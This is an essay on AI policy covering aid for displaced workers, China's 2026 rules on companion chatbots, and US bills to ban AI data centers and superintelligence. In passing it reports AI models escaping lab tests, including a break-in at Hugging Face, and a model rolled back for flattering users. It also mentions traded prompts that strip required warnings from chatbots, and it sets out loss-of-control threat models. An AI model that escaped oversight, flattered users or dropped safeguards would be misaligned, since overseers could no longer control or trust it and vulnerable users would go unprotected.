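Governments have rarely managed to replace the income that displaced workers lose. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance program offered longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance to people who lost jobs to foreign competition. Officials had to certify that trade had caused each loss, which was slow, expensive and partly a matter of judgment. According to research that Lehr and Restrepo cite, payments under the program rose by less than one cent for every dollar of income workers lost. Compensating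 workers displaced by AI would be harder, because a company can cut jobs for several reasons at once, and a graduate who was never hired has no lost job to certify.

Broader support, such as more generous unemployment insurance, reaches more people, but it also goes to some people AI has not affected and weakens the incentive to work. Lehr and Restrepo therefore recommend combining a stronger safety net with a temporary tax on the technology.

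Wage supplements would also be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that they would have to give the average worker in an automated occupation about $20,000 to provide the same benefit as their tax. That is about $20 billion for every million such workers. The tax costs the government less, partly because it passes the cost to other workers and to companies.

Tawil recommends pilot programs in wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Research on workers displaced by trade suggests that wage insurance raises their long-run earnings. Retraining has a mixed record. The benefits of one important US program faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Technical training has worked better than courses in sales or service, but technical jobs are also among the most exposed to AI.

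Supporting displaced workers can reduce the pressure to automate too much. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) analyzes how companies harm the wider economy when the workers they displace lose income. The more of that income workers recover through new jobs or transfers, the smaller the harm and the less excess automation there is. Retraining, wage insurance and help for new businesses would therefore leave less excess automation for a tax to correct.

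The main reason to combine limits on adoption with programs for displaced workers is that the programs take time to start. Chen roughly estimates that existing unemployment insurance responds within six months, new transfer programs take one to three years, and retraining and other labor market reforms take three to ten. If adoption continues at its 2026 pace, there may be time to design these programs well. If an AI that could do a remote employee's whole job appeared next year, most of the programs would arrive after the job losses, and only slower adoption or slower AI development could give them time to start.

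## China's rules on human-like chatbots and the time society needs to adapt

Displaced workers need time to find other jobs, and families, schools and lawmakers need time to adjust to new uses of AI. On 15 July 2026 China began to limit one of these uses, chatbots that act as a friend, partner or relative. If limits on deployment suit harms that arise from use, as is commonly claimed, they should work well here, because people cannot become dependent on a chatbot until they use it. The rules have changed what some young people do, but other users moved their companions to general chatbots with fewer safeguards.

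### What the rules require

Five Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued the rules in April. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to provide sustained emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft did not include the word "sustained", so the final scope is narrower.

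The main duties differ by age and by the state the user is in:

- Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They need a parent's consent before they offer any other human-like service to a child under 14.
- Adults may still have AI companions. But providers may not aim to replace social contact, flatter users into dependence or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions.
- Providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine and show a pop-up to anyone with signs of dependence. They must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
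- If a user seems close to suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as applying to users who show signs of dependence, but the article of the rules that requires the reminder sets no such condition.

Providers must send the provincial regulator a safety assessment before they launch a human-like service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone is harmed. That is trivial for a large technology company, so the regulators' power to shut down a service matters much more.

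The rules place few limits on AI development. Training data must come from lawful sources, and providers need a user's separate consent to train on sensitive conversations, but the rules don't cap computing power or capability. Latham & Watkins expect internal use and research to fall outside the rules. A Chinese company can therefore train a much stronger model, use it for its own research and sell it as a work assistant. The rules would not have prevented an escape from a test like the one at OpenAI in July.

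### What the companies switched off

ByteDance's Doubao is China's most popular chatbot, with over 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. It let users turn the general chatbot into an "agent", such as a tutor, assistant or boyfriend, with a fixed name, personality and tone. Chen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Are we human?* that this feature would close on 15 July. Alibaba planned to disable Qwen's human-like and user-made agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. Tencent had already removed the companion service from its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.

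The companies went further than the rules required. Adult companions were still legal, and an agent that only taught mathematics was exempt. ByteDance attributed the closure to "product function adjustments" and directed its users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. The rules set the date of the closure, but Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, quote an analyst who thinks the companies may also have wanted to spend less on a product with poor commercial prospects.

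The general chatbots stayed online. The companies removed a way of using their models, but the models were as capable on 16 July as the day before.

Some users grieved over the closure. NDTV's *Torn Apart* describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. Others tried to rebuild their companions by uploading old conversations to different apps. Doubao gave users until 15 October to export their data, but Qwen users lost access to their earlier conversations at the shutdown. The rules require providers to announce a closure in advance if they can, but do not require them to close gradually.

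### How good the evidence of harm is

The Chinese government's main concern is emotional dependence, especially among the young. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI. The second figure is alarming, but one survey cannot show whether AI made these children withdraw or withdrawn children turned to AI.

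A Stanford survey of 1,131 users of Character.ai, an American companion service, found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbots, and that use was associated with greater loneliness, according to Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc hạn chế các mối quan hệ tình cảm AI*. The survey has the same weakness, since loneliness could lead to chatbot use, chatbot use could lead to loneliness, or both.

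The gravest evidence comes from lawsuits in the United States, where families and others have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, alleging that their chatbots fostered dependence and in extreme cases led to suicide, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Courts have yet to test many of these claims, and the cases provide little evidence of how common such harm is. The evidence on sexual content is more direct. Sixth Tone reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores in 2023 over pornographic content. Its product manager said that 80% of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with the companions they made, though he did not say how many of those users were minors.

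Even a rare harm from AI companions would affect many people in China. Most estimates put the number of users there between 29 and 70 million, according to El Comercio's *Por qué China considera una amenaza la IA que imita las relaciones*. If one user in a thousand came to serious harm, that would be 29,000 to 70,000 people. Companions are also unusually popular there. In a 2025 survey of four countries, 28.7% of Chinese chatbot users had tried a social chatbot, compared with 9.2% in the United States, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala.

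AI companions help some people too. Song Wenxin, 22, moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age there. She told the Associated Press, in a story NDTV carried, that she needed someone patient to talk to, "and AI did the work". The Chinese government partly accepts this, since its rules encourage providers to expand into companionship for the elderly. Song also repeated a common suspicion that officials want young women to have children instead of virtual boyfriends.

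On this evidence, the ban on virtual partners for minors is easier to defend than the limits on adults. Children have less experience of real relationships to compare a chatbot with, and they lose little by waiting a few years.

### What has happened since July

Reports of the effects so far are based on a handful of interviews, several of them in state media. In Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* (2026), a 20-year-old student says that the new reminders help her keep track of time. A 16-year-old stopped using Doubao's companions when the feature closed. But Zhou Qi, a ninth-grade student, still uses an app in adult mode, where she can send more than 1,000 messages in one session. Other companion apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began asking for identity documents.

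Some users went to general chatbots instead. By November, so many people had virtual partners on DeepSeek that a change to the free app caused a backlash, according to City News Service's *How China's AI Boyfriends Ran Into DeepSeek's Server Bill*. One woman preferred DeepSeek to the dedicated companion apps because it had fewer restrictions. Users share and sell prompts that tell the model to leave out system notices and moral lectures, the kind of warning the rules require.

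DeepSeek had changed its app to save computing power. Users could no longer continue conversations that had been inactive for about a week, and the app locked every chat window once a user reached a daily quota. For heavy users this was much stricter than the legally required reminder every two hours, which they could easily ignore.

It is unclear whether the rules apply to these conversations. El Comercio notes that their wording could cover a general chatbot that someone treats as a partner. However, the rules appear to target apps built for that purpose. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticize the rules for imprecise definitions and for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They want regulators to consider mental health as well. At present, a healthy 17-year-old gets more protection than a severely depressed adult, at least until the adult shows signs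 of dependence or crisis.

The rules reduce users' privacy too. A provider can detect dependence or suicidal thoughts only by monitoring intimate conversations, and it must collect each user's age and, where needed, an emergency contact. The rules also prohibit content that threatens national security or the socialist system, and providers can use the same monitoring to detect political dissent.

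### The argument for waiting

If nobody knows how harmful a technology is, and some of the harm would be permanent, there is a reason to adopt it slowly at first. MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman formalized this argument in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to be dangerous, the sectors using it suffer damage, and some of them cannot switch back.

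Society learns about the danger by watching. Suppose people start with a probability p that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of λ per year. After t years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to

p × e^(−λt) / (p × e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

With a starting probability of 30% and a rate of 0.2 a year, the probability falls to about 14% after five years and 5% after ten. A sector that waits loses some years of benefit but avoids locking itself into a technology that may prove harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best adoption path is gradual and usually accelerates, with the sectors that face the least potential damage adopting first.

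They also find that faster technical progress makes slower adoption optimal if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A sector that adopts today gains today's benefit, but if it gets stuck with a harmful technology, the damage keeps growing as the technology becomes more powerful. So a government that could slow capability growth might be able to allow faster adoption, and one that cannot should be more cautious.

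In the model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they do not bear all the damage it causes. A uniform tax across sectors helps but is generally not enough, because potential harm differs by sector. That supports a rule like China's, which is strict about virtual partners for children but does not restrict work assistants.

How far the argument applies to companion chatbots depends on how much of the harm is permanent. An adult who regrets a year with a chatbot can stop, but a teenager who spent that year avoiding friends may find it much harder to make up for the lost time. Nobody has followed users long enough to know.

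### The argument for learning through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's basic model, knowledge arrives over time, however few people use the technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), give a reason to doubt this. They note that most observers, including researchers who had worried about AI for years, did not foresee that millions of people would fall in love with AI companions. If harms like this appear only when people use a product, a society learns little about them by keeping the product off the market.

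OpenAI has defended gradual public release on similar grounds. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition, unlike a sudden release after a long period of secrecy, gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks, and put regulation in place.

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had become far too eager to agree with people. The usual tests before release had looked fine, but none of them measured flattery. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not fully recognized how many people were using ChatGPT for personal advice. Laboratory tests could not easily have revealed this, because it depended on how people used the product.

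But the people this lesson came from had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and some may have been fragile. The company that ran the experiment also earns money from the product. Lessons from use can also take a long time to become policy. MiniMax withdrew Glow in April 2023, and China's rules on companions took effect more than three years later.

A government can resolve much of the disagreement by allowing use on a small scale and measuring it carefully. Acemoglu and Lensman's result favors a slow start, which still leaves some early users to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor's observation implies that someone must go first, but not that the first users should be children or number in the tens of millions.

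### Regulating applications and building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor belong to the "patient" camp that Tawil describes, which expects AI to change society over decades. They therefore want governments to regulate particular uses of AI and to build resilience, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong and recover from it. They favor measures that would be worthwhile in many possible futures, such as research on risks, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few organizations, which they think would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

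China's rules regulate one application of AI. Resilience would mean helping lonely people whichever app they use. Zhang (2026) makes this case in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, which says policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek comfort. Some of this support already exists on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which has a suicide prevention team that works around the clock and passes users' posts to the police. The team says it intervened successfully in 400 attempted suicides in the first half of 2025, El Comercio reports. Its work would be just as useful if AI companions had never existed, though it relies on close surveillance of what people post.

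The main objection is that very fast capability gains would leave society no time to adapt. The Chinese government took less than seven months to go from a first draft to rules in force, which is quick by most standards. If AI research became largely automated, companies could replace their models several times in that period, and the rules might describe products that no longer existed.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new AI abilities take time to affect society, and employers' slow adoption of AI supports them. Their argument fits companion chatbots less well, because a lonely person only has to download an app, while an office has to reorganize its work before AI changes much. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, up from about 602 million six months earlier, according to Amar Ujala. A more persuasive or lifelike companion could reach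 a large share of them within weeks through an update to an app they already have.

Their answer also does not address harms that start inside an AI company, before anyone outside adopts the model. Slower capability development would give regulators fewer new companion chatbots to catch up with, but it would not help the people who already depend on the current ones.

### Using the time

China's rules require safety assessments that could be used to study the rules' effects. Each assessment must cover the number of users, their ages, how long they spend in the app, how the provider handles emergencies and what people complain about. Provincial regulators review the reports every year. Researchers with these data could compare heavy users before and after July, or compare minors on apps with strict age checks to minors on apps without them.

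Foreign rules would allow further comparisons. Since the start of 2026, California has required companion services to block conversations about suicide and self-harm, according to The Decoder. Global Times reports that the United Kingdom has announced a minimum age of 18 for chatbots that offer romantic or sexual companionship. If children in one country fared better than children in another, the first country's rules would be worth copying.

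However, the Chinese rules provide for officials to share the assessments with other government departments and do not require anyone to publish them. If they stay private, parents, psychologists and foreign governments will learn little from the largest experiment of its kind. ByteDance and its competitors will still use what they learn about which companions people want to design the next ones.

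A limit like this can also leave people worse off if nothing replaces what it takes away. The 16-year-old who gave up Doubao's companions sometimes used them when he had a problem and did not know whom to talk to. Closing the feature removed the risk that he would come to depend on it, but he will need a friend, a parent or a school counselor to talk to instead.

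## Bans on data centers and on superintelligence

China's rules on companion chatbots restrict one use of AI, but two bills in the US Congress would restrict AI much more broadly. One would stop the construction of AI data centers, where companies train and run their models on specialized chips. The other would ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models until a new regulator had written safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont is a lead sponsor of both. The sponsors cite almost every risk that people attribute to AI, including lost jobs, surveillance, biological weapons and human extinction. If one limit could reduce all these risks, nobody would need to match limits to risks as the common claim recommends.

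### The data center bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers in the United States. The ban covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has high-power or liquid-cooled equipment. Existing data centers could keep running, but the bill might stop companies from replacing old chips with better ones, because it does not define "upgrading" and counts server racks as part of a data center.

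The moratorium would end only when Congress had expressly lifted it and passed laws to ensure, among other things, that:

- federal officials review and approve AI products before release
- policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth of AI companies
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and have the consent of the communities around them

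These conditions are so demanding that the moratorium could last many years, but none concerns what a company does with a model before release. Congress could meet them all without restricting tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the ban would at first cut off allies as well as rivals.

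In the bill's findings, the sponsors quote Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. They also note that a data center Meta is building in Louisiana will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

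Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version on 24 June. In her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she objects to immigration agents using AI to watch Americans and to people making sexually explicit deepfakes. Existing data centers can already support both, so halting new ones would not stop either. Neither chamber is likely to pass the bill, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

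### Sanders's letter to three companies

On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and asked them to pause AI development. His first main reason was that OpenAI had lost control of a model in July, and Anthropic and Meta had since reported escapes of their own. His second was that people had just used AI to create new viruses for the first time, which he feared could lead to biological weapons. The first reason concerns misalignment and the second misuse, but Sanders proposed a pause for both.

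He also called on the companies to keep their promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, and in 2025 Meta and OpenAI each described conditions under which they would stop development. He wrote that the Senate would act if the three companies did not.

The promises were weaker than the letter implied. Anthropic had dropped its pledge in February. OpenAI could decide when to end a halt under its own rule. It had just restricted internal work on Astra, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Altman still intended to release the model soon. The letter also left out Google and SpaceXAI, which could have carried on while the other three paused, whereas a law could bind all five companies.

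### The superintelligence bill

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the sponsors' own summary, the bill would:

- permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, after which companies would submit plans before development and need approval before public deployment
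- ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence

Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

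The bill regulates the companies' work more directly than the data center moratorium does. The new department would monitor advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. A regulator with that power could have intervened in OpenAI's tests in July.

The hardest part of a superintelligence ban is defining superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, first defined it to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That might have covered models already on sale, since judges had rated GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a professional's on most of the GDPval tasks. The bill they introduced narrowed this to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create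 New Federal Agency*. The bill kept the second half of the definition, AI able to destroy or disempower humanity.

The list of precursor traits is still broad. Any chatbot that can write a convincing lie has some capacity to deceive people, so a literal reading would cover most chatbots. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, which would leave the new department to decide what level of this capacity is too high.

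Employees of several AI companies support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Trump told the United Nations that week that he would encourage superintelligence, though he was using the word as a new name for AI in general. Casar promoted the bill again on 30 November in reply to Amodei's second essay, Common Dreams reports. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce both of theirs in January 2027.

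### The upstream argument

The best case for such broad measures is that nearly every threat model depends on a capable AI system. Better hacking skills help criminals and can help a misaligned model escape. A model that can do more kinds of work can displace more people and gives its owner more power. Slower growth in capability would therefore give software maintainers, workers, lawmakers and alignment researchers all more time, without anyone having to predict which harm will come first.

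Samuel Hammond makes this argument clearly in a statement that Zvi quotes. Until recently, human work was slow enough to leave gaps between generations of models. Researchers used these gaps to study new abilities and improve their tests, and everyone else used them to adapt. If AI does the research, the gaps will disappear. Hammond wants companies to create artificial "buffers" between large jumps in capability, and he says the dangers of not doing so include concentrated power, social upheaval, rogue AI and the spread of weapons.

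Hammond also notes that a regression on past release dates predicts a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he doubts that a daily schedule makes sense. Companies were nowhere near that pace in early December. But even longer gaps between releases could be too short, because volunteers who maintain open-source software were already months behind on repairs.

Alignment researchers and biosecurity experts could use the same delay without competing for it, as they might for money or staff. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, would use it for interpretability, outside auditors, automated alignment research and preparing for biological attacks. But some groups may have nothing under way. A pause does not retrain anyone by itself, and neither bill funds a retraining program.

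Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, bases his case for restraint mainly on the risk of losing control of AI. He argues that safety research takes time, and that no amount of later effort will help if developers build each generation of AI before they know how to make it safe. He suspects that the risks of biological weapons and mass unemployment strengthen the case. He is much less sure about concentrated power, because some kinds of restraint could make it worse.

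Hammond and Carlsmith defend slower progress, a much broader category than these two bills. A ban on data centers needs a stronger justification, because it limits computing power for every purpose.

### What a data center ban would do to each risk

A company divides its computing power among training, research experiments and serving customers. The moratorium would not specify which of these to cut. If demand kept growing, the company could protect its research by raising prices or rationing customers' use, which is the opposite of what the AI Futures Project's floors would require.

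The ban would also slow training less than its sponsors might hope, because better methods let companies do more with the same chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose companies would otherwise triple the computing power they use for training every year. If methods improve threefold a year, a year's progress would take two years under the ban. If methods improve sixtyfold, it would take about 15 months. Both figures assume that a chip shortage would not slow the search for better methods, but it probably would, since researchers need chips for experiments.

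**Loss of control.** The data center ban would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents ran on machines it already had. Over several years, slower growth in computing capacity would give developers more time to improve their sandboxes and monitoring.

**Misuse.** Criminals could keep using existing models, including open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Software maintainers would gain time to fix the thousands of flaws AI has already found. But they would pay more for the AI that helps them write patches, and a hospital's security team would have to compete with every other customer for the same chips. If the delay also held back foreign developers, it would be most valuable in biology, where vaccines and drugs take years to develop.

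**Jobs.** A ban on new data centers would make computing power scarce and AI labor more expensive, which would crudely limit its adoption. In this respect it would protect workers better than a limit on training alone, which would leave existing models cheap to use. But a tax on automation would raise money for displaced workers, whereas a shortage of data centers would let the companies that already own them charge more. The ban would at first make those companies richer, although its sponsors want the public to share in their wealth.

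A ban on new data centers could concentrate power, because the largest companies would keep the ones they have while new competitors could not build any. A cap on training runs would treat both groups more evenly.

The ban would also delay benefits. Casar hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs, and medical researchers need computing power to look for them. IFP cites the moratorium as an example of a poorly designed and possibly "draconian" response to public alarm. It mainly objects that the ban would slow AI research and keep new computing power from people trying to solve other problems.

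The superintelligence bill avoids much of this damage because companies could keep running models outside its bans and build data centers to serve more customers. But this creates another problem for when the pause ends.

### Progress that piles up during a halt

A halt could lead to a very large jump in AI ability when it ends, a problem known as an "overhang". This could happen if companies keep installing chips or improving their methods while they are barred from training stronger models. People would then have less warning than if progress had been gradual. The table uses Barnett's range to show by what factor the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability would fall during a halt.

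| Length of halt | Methods improve 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 1 year | 3 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 years | 9 | 100 | 3,600 |

The data center ban would keep American companies from installing more chips but would not restrict improvements in methods. During the pause in the superintelligence bill, companies could still add chips by continuing to build data centers. Passing both bills would address the growth in hardware, but methods could still improve.

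Barnett's answer is to restrict research that would increase general AI capabilities. He thinks governments would need a limit like this if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so officials could keep track of them and interview them about their work. The restriction would seriously intrude on scientific freedom, and it would fail once AI could do the research itself.

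A second answer is to end the halt gradually. A regulator could raise a training cap in small steps and require tests at each one, so companies could not use all their accumulated gains in one run. This would recreate Hammond's buffers, but only if the regulator could resist pressure from companies with idle chips. The data center bill has no such stages, though Congress could add them to any law that ends the moratorium.

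### If other countries carry on

Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the AI industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The data center bill's export ban partly addresses this objection, since it would stop developers from moving American chips to a country with looser rules. But it would also deny chips to allies, who might buy Chinese ones, and it would not stop China from using chips it already has or makes itself.

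Many people describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters who cooperate catch a stag but any of them can catch a hare alone. Each side's best choice is then to match the other.

In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose you value extinction at 0, a future led by your country at 100, one led by the rival at 40, and a shared one at 70. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the expected value to your country.

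| | Rival rushes | Rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Your country rushes | 33 | 50 |
| Your country goes slowly | 16 | 63 |

If the rival rushes, your country should rush too. With these risks, going slowly is the best response to a rival that goes slowly, even without a treaty to punish cheating, as long as you value a shared future at more than about 56.

The result depends on both governments believing in the danger. A leader who thinks the risk of extinction is zero gets a payoff of 100 from winning the race and 70 from patience, so he races regardless of what the rival does. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", which sounds much like this leader's view. Carlsmith warns that one party with mistaken beliefs can make the situation worse than either game. He is more hopeful about rules within a country, because a national government can already enforce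 them.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. He argues that the present danger makes it irrational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company, and that if one company halted, others would find it easier to stop. Mowshowitz does not agree yet but says he is much less confident in his disagreement than he was two weeks earlier. The evidence from November is mixed, since Anthropic delayed its training run but Google kept releasing models.

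### How governments could lose the choice

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what would make it impossible for governments to restrain AI later, even if they all wanted to. He has in mind a narrower limit than a data center ban, under which governments would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and let people keep using existing models.

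He argues that training is the best stage to limit because it is easier to monitor. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its parameters take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a hidden copy might already exist by then. The bill's ban on development is therefore much more important than its plan for destruction.

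He identifies 15 ways for governments to lose control, and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a dangerous model. The spread of chips to many small owners would be difficult to reverse. So would society's dependence on AI, because voters and companies resist limits on something they use every day. That dependence is a drawback of plans like IFP's and the AI Futures Project's, which would speed up the use of AI while slowing research. A government that wants to be able to restrain AI development later has some reason to care about the pace of adoption now.

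Barnett's plan assumes that today's models are not yet "catastrophically dangerous", a term he extends to any model that can substantially help to build a dangerous one. That assumption may already be out of date, because METR reportedly attributed most of Anthropic's recent speedup to AI doing AI research. If current models qualify, governments would have to monitor how people use them as well as how companies train new ones, and he considers monitoring use far harder.

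Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody can say in advance where the point of no return is. His institute campaigns against superintelligence, and that reasoning could justify almost any measure at any time, but the measures he recommends now are modest. Governments would track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to tell training from everyday use, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and talk to China.

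IFP, which dislikes broad bans, also wants better tracking of chip sales and research on verification. It expects this preparation to make a badly designed ban less likely, while Barnett wants to keep a well-enforced ban possible. Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". It would be useful even if no one later decided to stop, and Congress could do it without passing either of Sanders's bills.

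### When alignment makes misuse easier

The upstream argument assumes that time helps with every risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Misalignment or misuse?*, which considers future AI that surpasses people at virtually all mental work. A misaligned system of this kind may seek power for itself. A well-aligned one does what its operators want, so an operator who wants to seize power can rely on it more than on a system that ignores orders.

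They argue that many current alignment techniques, and likely improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it more useful to criminals as well as to honest users. They think some alignment methods could, in principle, avoid increasing misuse. To reduce the danger from aligned systems, they recommend good governance above all, along with making models more robust (for example, harder to manipulate) and adding external controls on what AI can do.

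Their argument concerns hypothetical systems. Developers today can make a model obedient and still use filters to refuse some customers. But filters do not restrain the developer, or a government that controls it. If a pause produced obedient superhuman AI and a single authority decided who could use it, the risk of loss of control would fall, but power would become much more concentrated.

The superintelligence bill would avoid this outcome while its ban held, because nobody could legally build such a system. But the pause on advanced AI would end, and a cabinet department would then decide which companies could proceed. Carlsmith worries about this kind of centralized control, especially in an international regime. If the department answered to a president who wanted the technology for himself, he could use its power to approve models to choose who gets them.
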